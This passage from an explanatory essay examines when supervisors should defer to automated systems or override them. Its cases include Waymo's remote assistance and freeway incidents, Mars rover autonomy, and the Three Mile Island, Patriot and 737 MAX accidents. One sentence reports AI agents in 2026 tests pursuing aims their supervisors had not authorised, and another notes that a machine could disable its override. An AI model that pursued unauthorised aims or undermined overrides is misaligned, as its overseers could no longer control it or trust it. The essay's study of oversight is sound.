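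The software update did not end the violations. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The inquiry will examine what caused the later incidents, so it could show how many followed a wrong answer from a remote assistant rather than a mistake by the car alone.

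### When the car does not know it needs help

Remote assistance depends on the car noticing that something is unclear. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed parts of freeways, and Waymo described the first cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix passed signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo concluded that the software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

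A driverless car can make a mistake without appearing to hesitate. Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that his robotaxi sped up in a construction zone in May, despite the signs and flashing lights. Police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo stopped freeway rides, updated its software in June and resumed the rides on 25 June, but the problem returned in the autumn. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past a police traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) explains that in a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them, often so that crews can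 clear debris or an accident ahead. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage in which an officer swerves in front of the robotaxi to slow it down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city that had them, Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the filing on closed lanes lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a collision or injury.

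The published accounts do not establish whether any of these cars consulted a remote assistant. The recall report attributes the spring incidents to the software and mentions no requests for help, and neither Kelety nor CBS News says whether staff were involved in November. A car that failed to recognise a construction zone would have had no reason to ask for help with it, and Waymo's assistants would not have been watching for the mistake because they do not monitor the cars.

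The remedy in June included "more Remote Assistance capability" once a car had entered a freeway construction zone. This could help a car leave the zone but would not prevent it from entering. A company could have people watch the cars continuously, but each person could then supervise far fewer cars, and the drone studies suggest that they would mostly notice what the software flagged.

### When many cars need help at once

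One assistant for every 43 cars is also enough only if the cars need help at different times. In December 2025, a fire cut power to part of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that Waymo's cars stalled at the unlit signals and blocked streets, holding up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down its service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

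HeadTopics does not say how many of the stalled cars were waiting for an answer, but a calculation shows how a shared problem can overwhelm remote staff. Suppose 700 cars are driving in the dark area, each meets an unlit signal every two minutes of driving, and every one stops to ask what to do. If each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds, 70 assistants can give 140 answers a minute. Each car gets an answer every five minutes on average, so it spends two minutes driving and three standing at a signal. This assumes that every assistant in the company is working on San Francisco and that no car elsewhere needs help.

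Answering the question once for the whole area would shorten that queue more effectively than answering each car faster. A supervisor who knows about the power cut can tell every car to treat an unlit signal as an all-way stop, or to finish its ride and park. The cars would then ask only about junctions where the instruction did not fit. Giving each car better advice would not shorten the queue. Halving the time per answer would help, but each car would still wait about 30 seconds at every dark signal, and a larger outage would bring back the longer wait.

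The cars also need a plan, like the transfer-of-control strategies described earlier, for when a supervisor is too busy to answer. A car that can still drive safely to the kerb should do so before it requests help, because a car stopped in the road can delay an ambulance even if it has avoided every collision.

### Refusing a "go" and obeying a closure

These cases support treating a remote "go" differently from a remote "stay out". As in the earlier lane example, a "go" should normally require the car and the assistant to agree. If the car has evidence that a stop arm is out or that somebody is in its path, it should not move just because the assistant says otherwise. In Austin, the car could have waited until the bus pulled away.

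The car could also have asked a second assistant. If it had been 90% sure that the signals were on, two independent "No" answers from people who are right 95% of the time would have raised the chance that they were off to about 98%. The two assistants would probably have watched the same video, though, so a closer view of the stop arm might have helped more than a second opinion.

The weight the car gives to an assistant's "go" should also depend on her reason for it. If she thinks the school bus's stop arm is folded, she is judging something the car has a better view of. If the police have just told her that a road has reopened, she has information the car lacks, and the car should give her answer much more weight, though it should still check for people and vehicles in the way. Software could distinguish these cases if assistants recorded the source of their information along with the answer.

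Knowledge of a closure should bind the car more strongly. The Phoenix construction zones had been planned in advance, so the closures could have been known before any car reached the ramp. A closed lane may look drivable to a car's sensors, so a road that looks clear is poor evidence that the lane is open. If the central record of closures is wrong, the usual result is a detour. Unlike a right to ask for help, a rule that keeps the car out works even when the car hasn't detected anything unusual.

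Waymo has used this kind of limit for floods. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane that they might not get through and still only slow down. The report also records that while engineers worked on the software, Waymo updated the cars' maps and tightened the weather limits on where and when they could operate. These limits did not depend on the car judging the water's depth correctly.

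If a car is already inside a closed zone, the supervisor should tell it to leave but let it choose how, because stopping at once could put it in front of a construction vehicle or in fast traffic.

No central record would have listed the traffic break on Interstate 280 unless the police had reported it as it happened. The car had to recognise the officers' authority for itself. The second recall of 19 November concerns a similar problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a car briefly lost sight of an officer whose directions it had been following. According to AutoSpies, the officer had signalled the car to stop, but passing traffic then blocked its view, and it moved off because the junction looked clear. It hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. A car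 should keep obeying an instruction to stop, even after losing sight of the officer, until somebody withdraws it or there is good evidence that it no longer applies.

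## Spacecraft, rovers and crews under signal delay

A remote assistant can answer a driverless car within seconds, but a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, compared with 1.2 seconds for the Moon (ASU News, *Autonomous spacecraft?*, 2020). At the longest delay, an engineer who sees a Mars rover heading for trouble is seeing what happened 22 minutes ago, and her order to stop will take another 22 minutes to arrive. NASA's Perseverance rover covers about 93 metres an hour when it drives itself, so it would travel about 68 metres in those 44 minutes.

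Often there is no link to Earth at all. Controllers lose touch with a rover when Mars's rotation carries it to the side facing away from Earth, as the engineer Raymond Francis explains in *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets*. In *From Space to Street*, Vera (2025) expects human missions to Mars to face blackouts of up to two weeks.

Supervisors in spaceflight cannot correct an action under way, so they have to decide beforehand what to delegate to the local system. The earlier calculation for ageing information applies more to some kinds of information than to others. Rocks and slopes hardly change in 22 minutes, so an old photograph of them is still accurate, but information about the rover's position, tilt and wheel grip goes out of date. Engineers also lack close-up photographs of ground that the rover's cameras have not yet reached.

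### Who chooses the rover's path

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) plan each day of Perseverance's work, choosing its destination, mapping a general route, marking areas it must avoid and setting limits on things such as tilt and wheel slip. Once the drive begins, the rover takes stereo photographs and builds a three-dimensional map. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, the rover looks up to 15 metres ahead and picks a path around any obstacles. This is delegated control, as with the drone plays described earlier, except that nobody can watch the drive as it happens.

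The engineers also decide how much of each drive to delegate. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the roughly 42.3 km that Perseverance had driven by 11 December 2025.

| Driving mode | Who chooses the path | What the rover does about an obstacle on its map | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | The rover | Steers around it | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Engineers | Stops | 0.6% |
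| Unguarded | Engineers | Ignores the map and follows the path | 23.4% |

NASA usually gives a higher figure. When Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world in October 2026, its project manager told Reuters that 90% of its drives were autonomous, or "with no human intervention", as Geo.tv put it in *Nasa's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* (2026). The figures differ because they count different drives as autonomous. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, explain that the 90% includes unguarded drives on which the rover mapped the terrain. On those drives, which made up about 15% of the total distance by September 2024, the rover was following a path from Earth.

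The share of the distance for which the rover chose its own path matters more to the question of deference. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) puts the odometer at 45.22 km on 11 October 2026. By then the share was between about 70%, if the rover had chosen none of its path since the previous December, and about 77%, if it had chosen all of it. Both figures are far above the roughly 5% that Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026) gives for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

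Faster computing explains much of the change. Earlier rovers had to stop to process their pictures, but Perseverance can process them while driving. It averaged about 93 metres an hour when it chose its own path and 82 when it followed a path sent from Earth and did not check for obstacles, so engineers no longer lose time by letting the rover choose. In 2023 it crossed a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in roughly a third of the time other NASA rovers would have needed, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*.

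### What happens when the rover stops

The rover's engineers call any unplanned interruption of a driving command a fault, but many faults are routine. They expect every self-driven trip to end with one, because the rover keeps going until it reaches its time limit. If the rover finds no acceptable path, it stops and waits for new instructions. Verma and colleagues regard most such stops as successes because the rover has avoided an obstacle that nobody knew about.

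A stop can also show that the engineers were wrong. In autumn 2024 they planned a route up a slope called Summerland Trail, which looked like ground that rovers had crossed easily before. The surface was loose, and drive after drive halted because the rover measured too much wheel slip. Looking at the whole hill, the engineers then noticed rocks poking through on its northern side and guessed that the grip would be better there. They moved the route and got the rover to the top by driving it partly sideways and backwards.

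Weeks later the engineers had good reason to relax one of the rover's own stopping rules. Perseverance measures its progress by comparing successive photographs, and two drives halted on very bland ground because it could not find enough features to track. For the next drive, the engineers switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew from the mechanical design that the rover could free itself even if its wheels turned for 20 metres without moving it forward, and the earlier drives had shown that the ground was firm. The measurements kept failing for the first 26 metres, then recovered. The engineers had overridden the local system, but they did so before the drive and replaced one limit with another.

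Limits can also be wrong. Perseverance landed with a rule against driving itself up slopes steeper than 16 degrees, which engineers had based on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. The rule did little harm for three years. Then, between 20 March and 24 May 2024, the software could not find an acceptable path through steep slopes and dense rocks, and engineers had to guide the rover by hand. They have since run thousands of simulations, raised the limit to 24 degrees and reduced the clearance required beneath the rover to 20 centimetres. An overcautious limit resembles a wrong override repeated on every slope the rover could safely climb, until someone changes the setting. This kind of mistake is easier to find than most wrong overrides because the halts leave a record.

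### Letting Curiosity choose its own rocks

Choosing a scientific target is less clearly a job for the local system, because the best target depends on what scientists want to learn. On the Mars rover Curiosity, software called AEGIS makes some of these choices for ChemCam, a laser instrument that analyses the composition of rocks. Scientists first describe the kind of target they want. The software finds candidate rocks in a photograph, measures features such as size, shape and brightness, discards unsafe or unsuitable ones, and ranks the rest against the description. It can then point the laser without waiting for Earth. In a second mode, it corrects the aim at a chosen target by a few thousandths of a radian, or about a centimetre at a distance of 3 metres.

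*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that the software picked the material scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time over the last 2.5 km of driving in the study, through terrain the rover had not explored before. Without intelligent targeting, the expected figure was about 24%. Every observation also produced a successful chemical measurement.

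The trial shows that scientists could give the software a preference for a kind of rock and rely on it to apply that preference. It does not show that they would have picked the same rock, or done worse, with the photographs in front of them. The sample was probably also small, because the rover used AEGIS only 54 times between May 2016 and April 2017. But if scientists had wanted to choose for themselves, they would have had to wait for the photographs, and the rover would have lost observing time. A poor choice by AEGIS wasted a few laser shots, and the scientists could still pick another rock later.

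This made it easy to defer to the software without giving up the decision altogether. JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* describes AEGIS as an added capability that gave scientists a head start after a drive, while they continued to choose most of ChemCam's targets themselves. By 2018 it had become a routine part of the mission, according to *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018). NASA also planned to use it on Perseverance, whose laser instrument is SuperCam.

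### Crews who cannot wait for an answer

Astronauts on the International Space Station work with a large team of specialists who command the station, solve safety-critical problems and guide the crew through complex tasks. A crew near Mars could not get that help in time. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes a 2012 test of the effect of signal delay in a mock spacecraft at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Four crews took part, each with a commander who had flown in space and three experienced trainers or flight controllers. Eight flight controllers supported them from another building.

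Each run lasted two hours and contained 12 activities, such as inspecting exercise equipment and filling a water tank. In some runs, a valve and a power converter failed or a crew member fell ill. The researchers compared one-way delays of 50 and 300 seconds, and two ways of working. In the first, crews had electronic copies of paper procedures, simple alarms and a voice link, much as on the station. In the second, software diagnosed electrical faults and recommended a procedure, and both teams could follow the crew's progress on a shared display and send text messages.

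Crews completed about one fewer activity per run on average under the longer delay, and the new tools made little difference to that. Workload changed more. With the older tools, crews' average rating rose from 3.25 at 50 seconds to 4.1 at 300 seconds, on a scale where anything above 3 means the workload should be reduced. With the new tools, it stayed flat or fell slightly. Controllers' workload tended to rise with delay with both sets of tools, and some controllers found that the extra information gave them more to monitor. Both crews and controllers found it harder to coordinate under the longer delay and easier with the new tools.

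The tools also led the crew to act first and report afterward. One crew member recalled that the software had recommended a procedure, and that the crew had finished it by the time controllers confirmed it. A controller said there was "little need for us to do anything other than concur". That saved time, but both teams were relying on the same diagnosis, so the controllers' agreement was a weaker check than it seemed. Frank and colleagues do not report any case in which the software identified the wrong part as faulty, which would have been a much harder test of whether controllers could still catch a mistake.

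These results are better evidence about tools than about authority, because the researchers did not formally give crews more power to decide. They also introduced all the tools together, so we cannot tell which one helped. Every crew used the older tools first and may have improved with practice. Participants rated the realism as moderate, mainly because the mock spacecraft was much simpler than a real one. Frank and colleagues think crews had enough spare capacity to finish their work by trying harder, in which case delay would do more harm in a real emergency.

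Two longer habitat simulations in 2009, the 105-day Mars 500 simulation and an undersea mission, included 20-minute delays, but neither simulated a system failure. HI-SEAS's *Mission Operational Autonomy* compares crews in a simulated planetary habitat, who had nearly full autonomy and a 20-minute delay, with space station astronauts, who have little autonomy and a live link. Because the groups differ in both autonomy and delay, the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

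### What the ground still knows

Even a well-trained crew lacks much of what the ground team knows about engineering, schedules and medicine. Controllers can put some of this knowledge into rules in advance. The rules for the 2012 test called for crews to replace air filters every 50 days but listed the filters as certified for 75. They also required an outside inspection within 24 hours of a suspected meteor strike. A crew short of time could work out from these rules that it could delay the filter change for weeks but not the inspection.

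Some decisions stayed with the specialists. The crew had to photograph the exercise machine, which had been making a grinding noise, and wait for permission to use it. With 20 minutes of analysis and a five-minute signal delay each way, the answer would take at least half an hour. Waiting was reasonable because exercising later harmed nobody, and the crew had no other resistance machine if they broke this one.

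Rover supervisors also consider plans that span years. Perseverance's designers allowed each driving and steering motor only five abrupt brake closures over the whole mission, because each one can damage the brake. By early 2024, one steering motor had used three of its five in 156 Martian days. Engineers stopped driving until they found the cause and changed the motor settings. A rover that assessed only the next few metres would have had no reason to stop, but NASA wanted Perseverance to last long enough to hand its samples to a future mission.

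Engineers and scientists on Earth also decide which risks are worth taking, while the rover's limits stop the work if the drill loses its hold. In March 2025 they let the rover grind an uneven rock that exceeded their guidelines, because scientists badly wanted to study it. The drill slipped and the attempt failed. In July they tried a rock so small that it began to move, but the rover had already ground a usable patch before its force limit stopped the drill.

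Some of this knowledge is moving to the rover. In February 2026, Perseverance matched its own photographs to a map made from orbit and corrected its estimate of its position, which lets it drive further before it needs help. The processor it uses for this has faulty memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree to within about 10 centimetres. This catches random memory errors but would not catch a mistake in the map, because both runs use the same one.

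Software on Earth has also begun to help plan rover routes. In December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres on two days along waypoints produced by generative AI. Engineers first ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. They had time to do this because the rover was not yet moving.

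### When the supervisor can still step in

Setting a goal, limits and a safe response in advance would also suit a supervisor with a live link. But a rover has no traffic around it and can usually stop and wait for a day without making matters worse. Aircraft and cars often cannot, so their designers also have to plan what the machine does once it reaches a limit.

The rover's record also cannot show how often a supervisor with a live link should intervene. Engineers choose the driving mode to suit the terrain, so a simple comparison of self-driven and hand-planned trips would partly compare easy ground with hard ground. Nobody has driven the same rover over the same slope both on its own and with an engineer correcting it as it went, because the signal delay makes live correction impossible.

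Lunar missions are more like the cases on Earth than Mars missions are. Frank and colleagues cite a study in which an expert guided untrained people to take good ultrasound images despite a delay of up to 5 seconds. If a supervisor needs 20 seconds to decide on a veto, a machine on the Moon would have to wait only 22.4 seconds for it, compared with more than 44 minutes on Mars at its farthest.

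## Accidents in which people overrode or trusted the wrong side

When Perseverance stops on a slope it could have climbed, engineers can study the data and change a setting before the next drive. But in a power station or an airliner, people may discover only after an accident that they trusted the wrong side. Official inquiries then reconstruct who knew what and when.

### Three Mile Island: cutting back the emergency cooling

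A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling water. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the turbine and the reactor then shut down automatically, pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve stuck open, and cooling water poured out as steam.

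At Three Mile Island, emergency pumps started automatically and forced more water into the system, but the operators cut back the flow. The water level around the reactor core fell, and the core overheated and partly melted. Most of the radiation stayed inside the plant. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) put the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion even if the reactor could run again.

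The operators had the authority to turn the pumps down, and their instruments seemed to justify it. A control panel light seemed to show that the relief valve had closed, but the President's Commission found that it showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. No instrument measured whether water covered the core, because the vessel around it was always full in normal operation. The operators relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls the pressure. That level was high, and they had learned not to let the tank fill completely. But the stuck-open valve was at the top of this tank, so the level there could stay high while the core was losing water.

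The two readings also seemed to support each other, since a closed valve and a nearly full tank both suggested there was no leak. Unlike the old video in the earlier driving example, the light was up to date, but it showed the order sent to the valve, and the operators needed a measurement of the valve's position.

The operators were wrong to override the emergency cooling. The Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if they had left it on, but it did not accept "operator error" as a full explanation. Their training had not prepared them for such a confusing accident, and they could have read the written procedures as telling them to do what they did. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The control room displayed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but nothing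 showed directly that the water was turning to steam at those values.

A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor's steam system, noticed that operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling in a similar accident at another plant. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, he urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none, and the operators at Three Mile Island never received his warning.

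The leak lasted more than two hours, and closing a backup valve would have stopped it, so lack of time was less of a problem than lack of understanding. According to the Commission, the industry had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid less attention to small leaks. Equipment must handle large breaks automatically because people cannot react fast enough, but small leaks leave people time to act, so they need to understand what is happening.

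### The Patriot shootings: accepting a false target

The Patriot missile system uses radar to track objects in the air and a computer to classify them. Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about one minute to decide whether the computer was right. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

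The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why an air-defence computer mistook the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an identification signal. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. Like a missile, the Tornado also did not answer the signal, because its identification equipment was faulty, probably after a power supply failure. The airmen did not know this, and such a failure did not necessarily trigger a cockpit warning.

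The Patriot crew had the authority to fire in self-defence, but few ways to check the classification. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery. The British board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if it had understood the wider situation. The crew also lacked the codes for one of the coalition aircraft's identification signals, though the codes might not have helped if the Tornado's equipment had no power.

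The British board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited, but the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also found that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it listed those rules as a contributory factor.

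On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, even though more people had checked the target this time. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake, as did a second battery soon after. Each report made the crews and the command centre more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

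As with the car and supervisor who relied on the same dirty camera, the batteries' agreement was strong evidence only if their errors were independent. The public summary of the investigation did not explain why the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile, so it is unclear how much the two batteries' errors had in common.

The crews also needed to consider how rare enemy missiles were. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted 9 ballistic missile engagements during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile. If Patriot had detected every missile but mistaken one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have reported slightly more false missiles than real ones. For the same reason, a missing transponder reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. If the equipment had failed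 on only 1% of flights, 410 friendly flights would have given no reply.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Hawley (2007) found that operational tests had already revealed problems with Patriot's classifications. Developers did not fully fix them, and the information did not reach crew training or procedures, so the crews may not have known how far to trust the computer. The Army's training emphasised routine drills over judgement, and inexperienced people often held key positions. Hawley therefore warns against blaming the operators too much, because they largely did what the Army had taught them to do.

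The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. More control might prevent some wrong shootings, but using it would take time. The board acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require Patriot's largely automatic design. None of the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

In a similar accident in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two returning Navy jets for anti-ship missiles and fired at them. Task & Purpose reports that the ship destroyed one jet, whose crew ejected, and nearly hit the other. The sailors on watch did not clearly understand which of their identification functions were working, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. A supervisor who does not know that an identification check has failed may take the lack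 of a friendly identification as evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: one faulty sensor

At Three Mile Island and in Iraq, people knew that a system was making or proposing a decision. The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had not been told about the automatic system that pushed down the nose of their Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft crashed into the sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board.

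The function, called MCAS, lowered the nose when a sensor indicated the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on a single sensor, which was faulty, so it pushed the nose down when it should not have. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that Indonesian investigators called the function's design and certification inadequate and found that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned it.

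The captain had authority over the aircraft, but a pilot cannot sensibly decide whether to defer to a function or override it without knowing it exists. On Miller's account, delegation requires knowingly handing over choices, which Lion Air's pilots had never done with MCAS.

The previous crew had met similar problems on the same aircraft and landed it. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) explains that the record of the defect after that flight was incomplete and that nobody corrected the fault. The design was therefore only part of the explanation. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) states that the Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors.

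Less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes that it was daylight, with good enough visibility to fly by sight. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators' conclusion that incorrect sensor data had made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

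MCAS operated aboard the aircraft, but its information about the aircraft's state depended on one sensor's reading. A second sensor would have provided a check. If each sensor gave a false reading on one flight in 100,000, and their faults were independent, both would give false readings on the same flight only once in 10 billion flights. A function that acted only when the sensors agreed would rarely act on false data, but it would also stay off if one sensor failed when the pilots needed its help.

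In August 2026, OpenAI and independent investigators reported that during tests in July, some of the company's AI agents knew their surroundings well but pursued aims their supervisors had not authorised. The agents' better local information did not justify deferring to them, because the case for delegation also depends on agents and supervisors having the same aims.

### What an accident report can establish

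An inquiry is good at explaining how a failure came about. The President's Commission took more than 150 formal depositions and traced the causes from a misleading light back to a memo written a year earlier. An afternoon's experiment would not reveal this history. Investigators can also work out what would have happened if one decision had been different, as EUROCONTROL did with its simulations of Überlingen. The Commission reached the same kind of conclusion about the emergency cooling, and that conclusion is much firmer than a claim about how operators generally behave.

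Knowing the outcome of an accident can still distort the explanation. Anyone reading about Three Mile Island today knows that the valve was open, which makes the high temperature and falling pressure look like obvious clues. The operators had to pick those clues out of more than 100 alarms. Investigators can reduce this hindsight bias by reconstructing what people could see at each moment, but they still know the outcome. The Commission was convinced that an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable". One accident cannot prove that, although the earlier mistake with the emergency cooling makes it more plausible.

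Investigators can also disagree about the same flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accepted that MCAS belonged in the probable cause of the Ethiopian accident but disputed the rest of the draft finding, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. When the Ethiopian report left out the NTSB's comments, the agency published them, arguing that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2022). It later added further objections (NTSB, 2023).

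National loyalties could have influenced both sides, since Boeing is American and the airline is Ethiopian. But French investigators also said the final report had ignored or suppressed information from the flight recorders, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. That gives the American criticism more weight, though it does not excuse the design, which both sides considered part of the cause.

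### Why accidents cannot show how often deference works

Inquiries begin with a bad outcome, so they miss most of the occasions when people trusted or overrode a machine without harm. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an operator from another plant recalls that his crew turned off the same kind of pumps 18 months before Three Mile Island because "we were told to do it that way". Their decision was much like the one at Three Mile Island, but it never became famous.

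Accident files can be misleading because they leave out the accidents that overrides prevented. Suppose operators override an automatic system 1,000 times. In 900 cases they are right, and 90 of those overrides prevent an accident. In the other 100 they are wrong, and 10 of those overrides cause one. The accident file will contain 10 harmful overrides and no helpful ones, so it will seem to strongly favor deferring to the system, even though always deferring would have led to 90 accidents instead of 10.

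Even when some of the uneventful cases are known, the rate depends on which ones are counted, so the two Patriot shootings can produce very different rates.

| Cases counted | Friendly aircraft shot down | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All coalition sorties | 2 of about 41,000 | 0.005% |
| All engagements by US Patriot units | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Engagements of supposed ballistic missiles | 1 of 10 | 10% |
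| Engagements of supposed anti-radiation missiles | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The 18% figure, which Hawley uses, comes closest to answering the question a crew faces when its computer reports a missile, but 11 engagements are too few to estimate the rate well. If they were a random sample, they would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The last row covers the classification that led to the Tornado's destruction, and it contains only one case.

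These rates don't measure how well the crews decided when to trust the computer. Measuring that would require knowing how often the computer misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire, which the Defense Science Board's public summary does not report. The board also says there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the shootings.

Drawing a general rule from any one of these accidents would therefore be a mistake. Three Mile Island seems to support leaving automatic systems alone, while the Patriot shootings seem to support questioning them. A supervisor who knew both lessons would still need to work out which one applied to her situation.

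Accidents are more useful for designing tests than for estimating how often each side is right. The Defense Science Board's full report, which Hawley quotes, recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios that included surprises. A simulator could present a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder in one run and a real missile in the next, to measure whether crews could tell them apart. To estimate rates in actual service, organisations would have to examine ordinary disagreements as carefully as accidents. The inquiry into the Austin school bus may explain one wrong answer from a remote assistant, but counting how many of the other answers were right would require the company's logs.

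## Who should have the last word, and who answers for it

Organisations have to decide whether the supervisor or the system gets the final say before they know how often each is right, and somebody has to answer for the result after an accident. A common view is that a person should always be able to override the machine. Critics reply that people often have this power in name only, and that the person who holds it may be blamed for failures she could not have prevented.

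### The case for a human override

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, argue that machines should defer to people because people answer for whatever an automated system does, including what it does while running by itself. Under their design principle, "Defer to People", users must be free to take over from the system completely at any time. They say designers should provide a manual override, but should also stop the automation from swaying people's judgement too strongly and help them break away from its advice when it is wrong.

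The principle is one of fourteen that the researchers drew from 120 articles and revised after feedback from 21 practitioners. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how well the principles work in practice, so this is informed advice, much like that of Fitts and colleagues.

The main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its crashes show why pilots need an override that works, although the Lion Air crew also needed to know about MCAS, the automated function that pushed the plane's nose down.

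A machine may also have the wrong aims, and an override gives some protection if the machine doesn't disable it. Even a machine with the right aims can be wrong about the world without detecting it. Jalaeian and colleagues describe a driverless car that might treat a clear road as full of obstacles because its sensors are muddy. The car has no clean view to compare with the muddy one, but a person with another camera does.

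The value of this outside check depends on how often the supervisor steps in wrongly. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and 100 of them are dangerous. A supervisor who catches 80% of the dangerous decisions prevents 80 failures. If she also stops 1% of the good decisions, she makes 999 wrong overrides. Her right to intervene is then worth having only if a failure does at least 12.5 times as much harm as a wrong override. That is easily true for a delivery robot, since a needless stop does little harm, but it may not be true for a reactor's emergency cooling, where a needless shutdown could do serious damage.

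The argument that people should have the last word because they answer for outcomes also has a gap. Fairness requires that people's control match their responsibility. Giving them more control is one way to do this, but an organisation could instead leave the decision to the machine and hold the company that built or runs it responsible for the result.

### Authority without the means to use it

Jalaeian and colleagues warn that overloaded users will have to answer for "automated actions they cannot possibly control". They therefore want users to have both the time and the right to monitor the automation and intervene.

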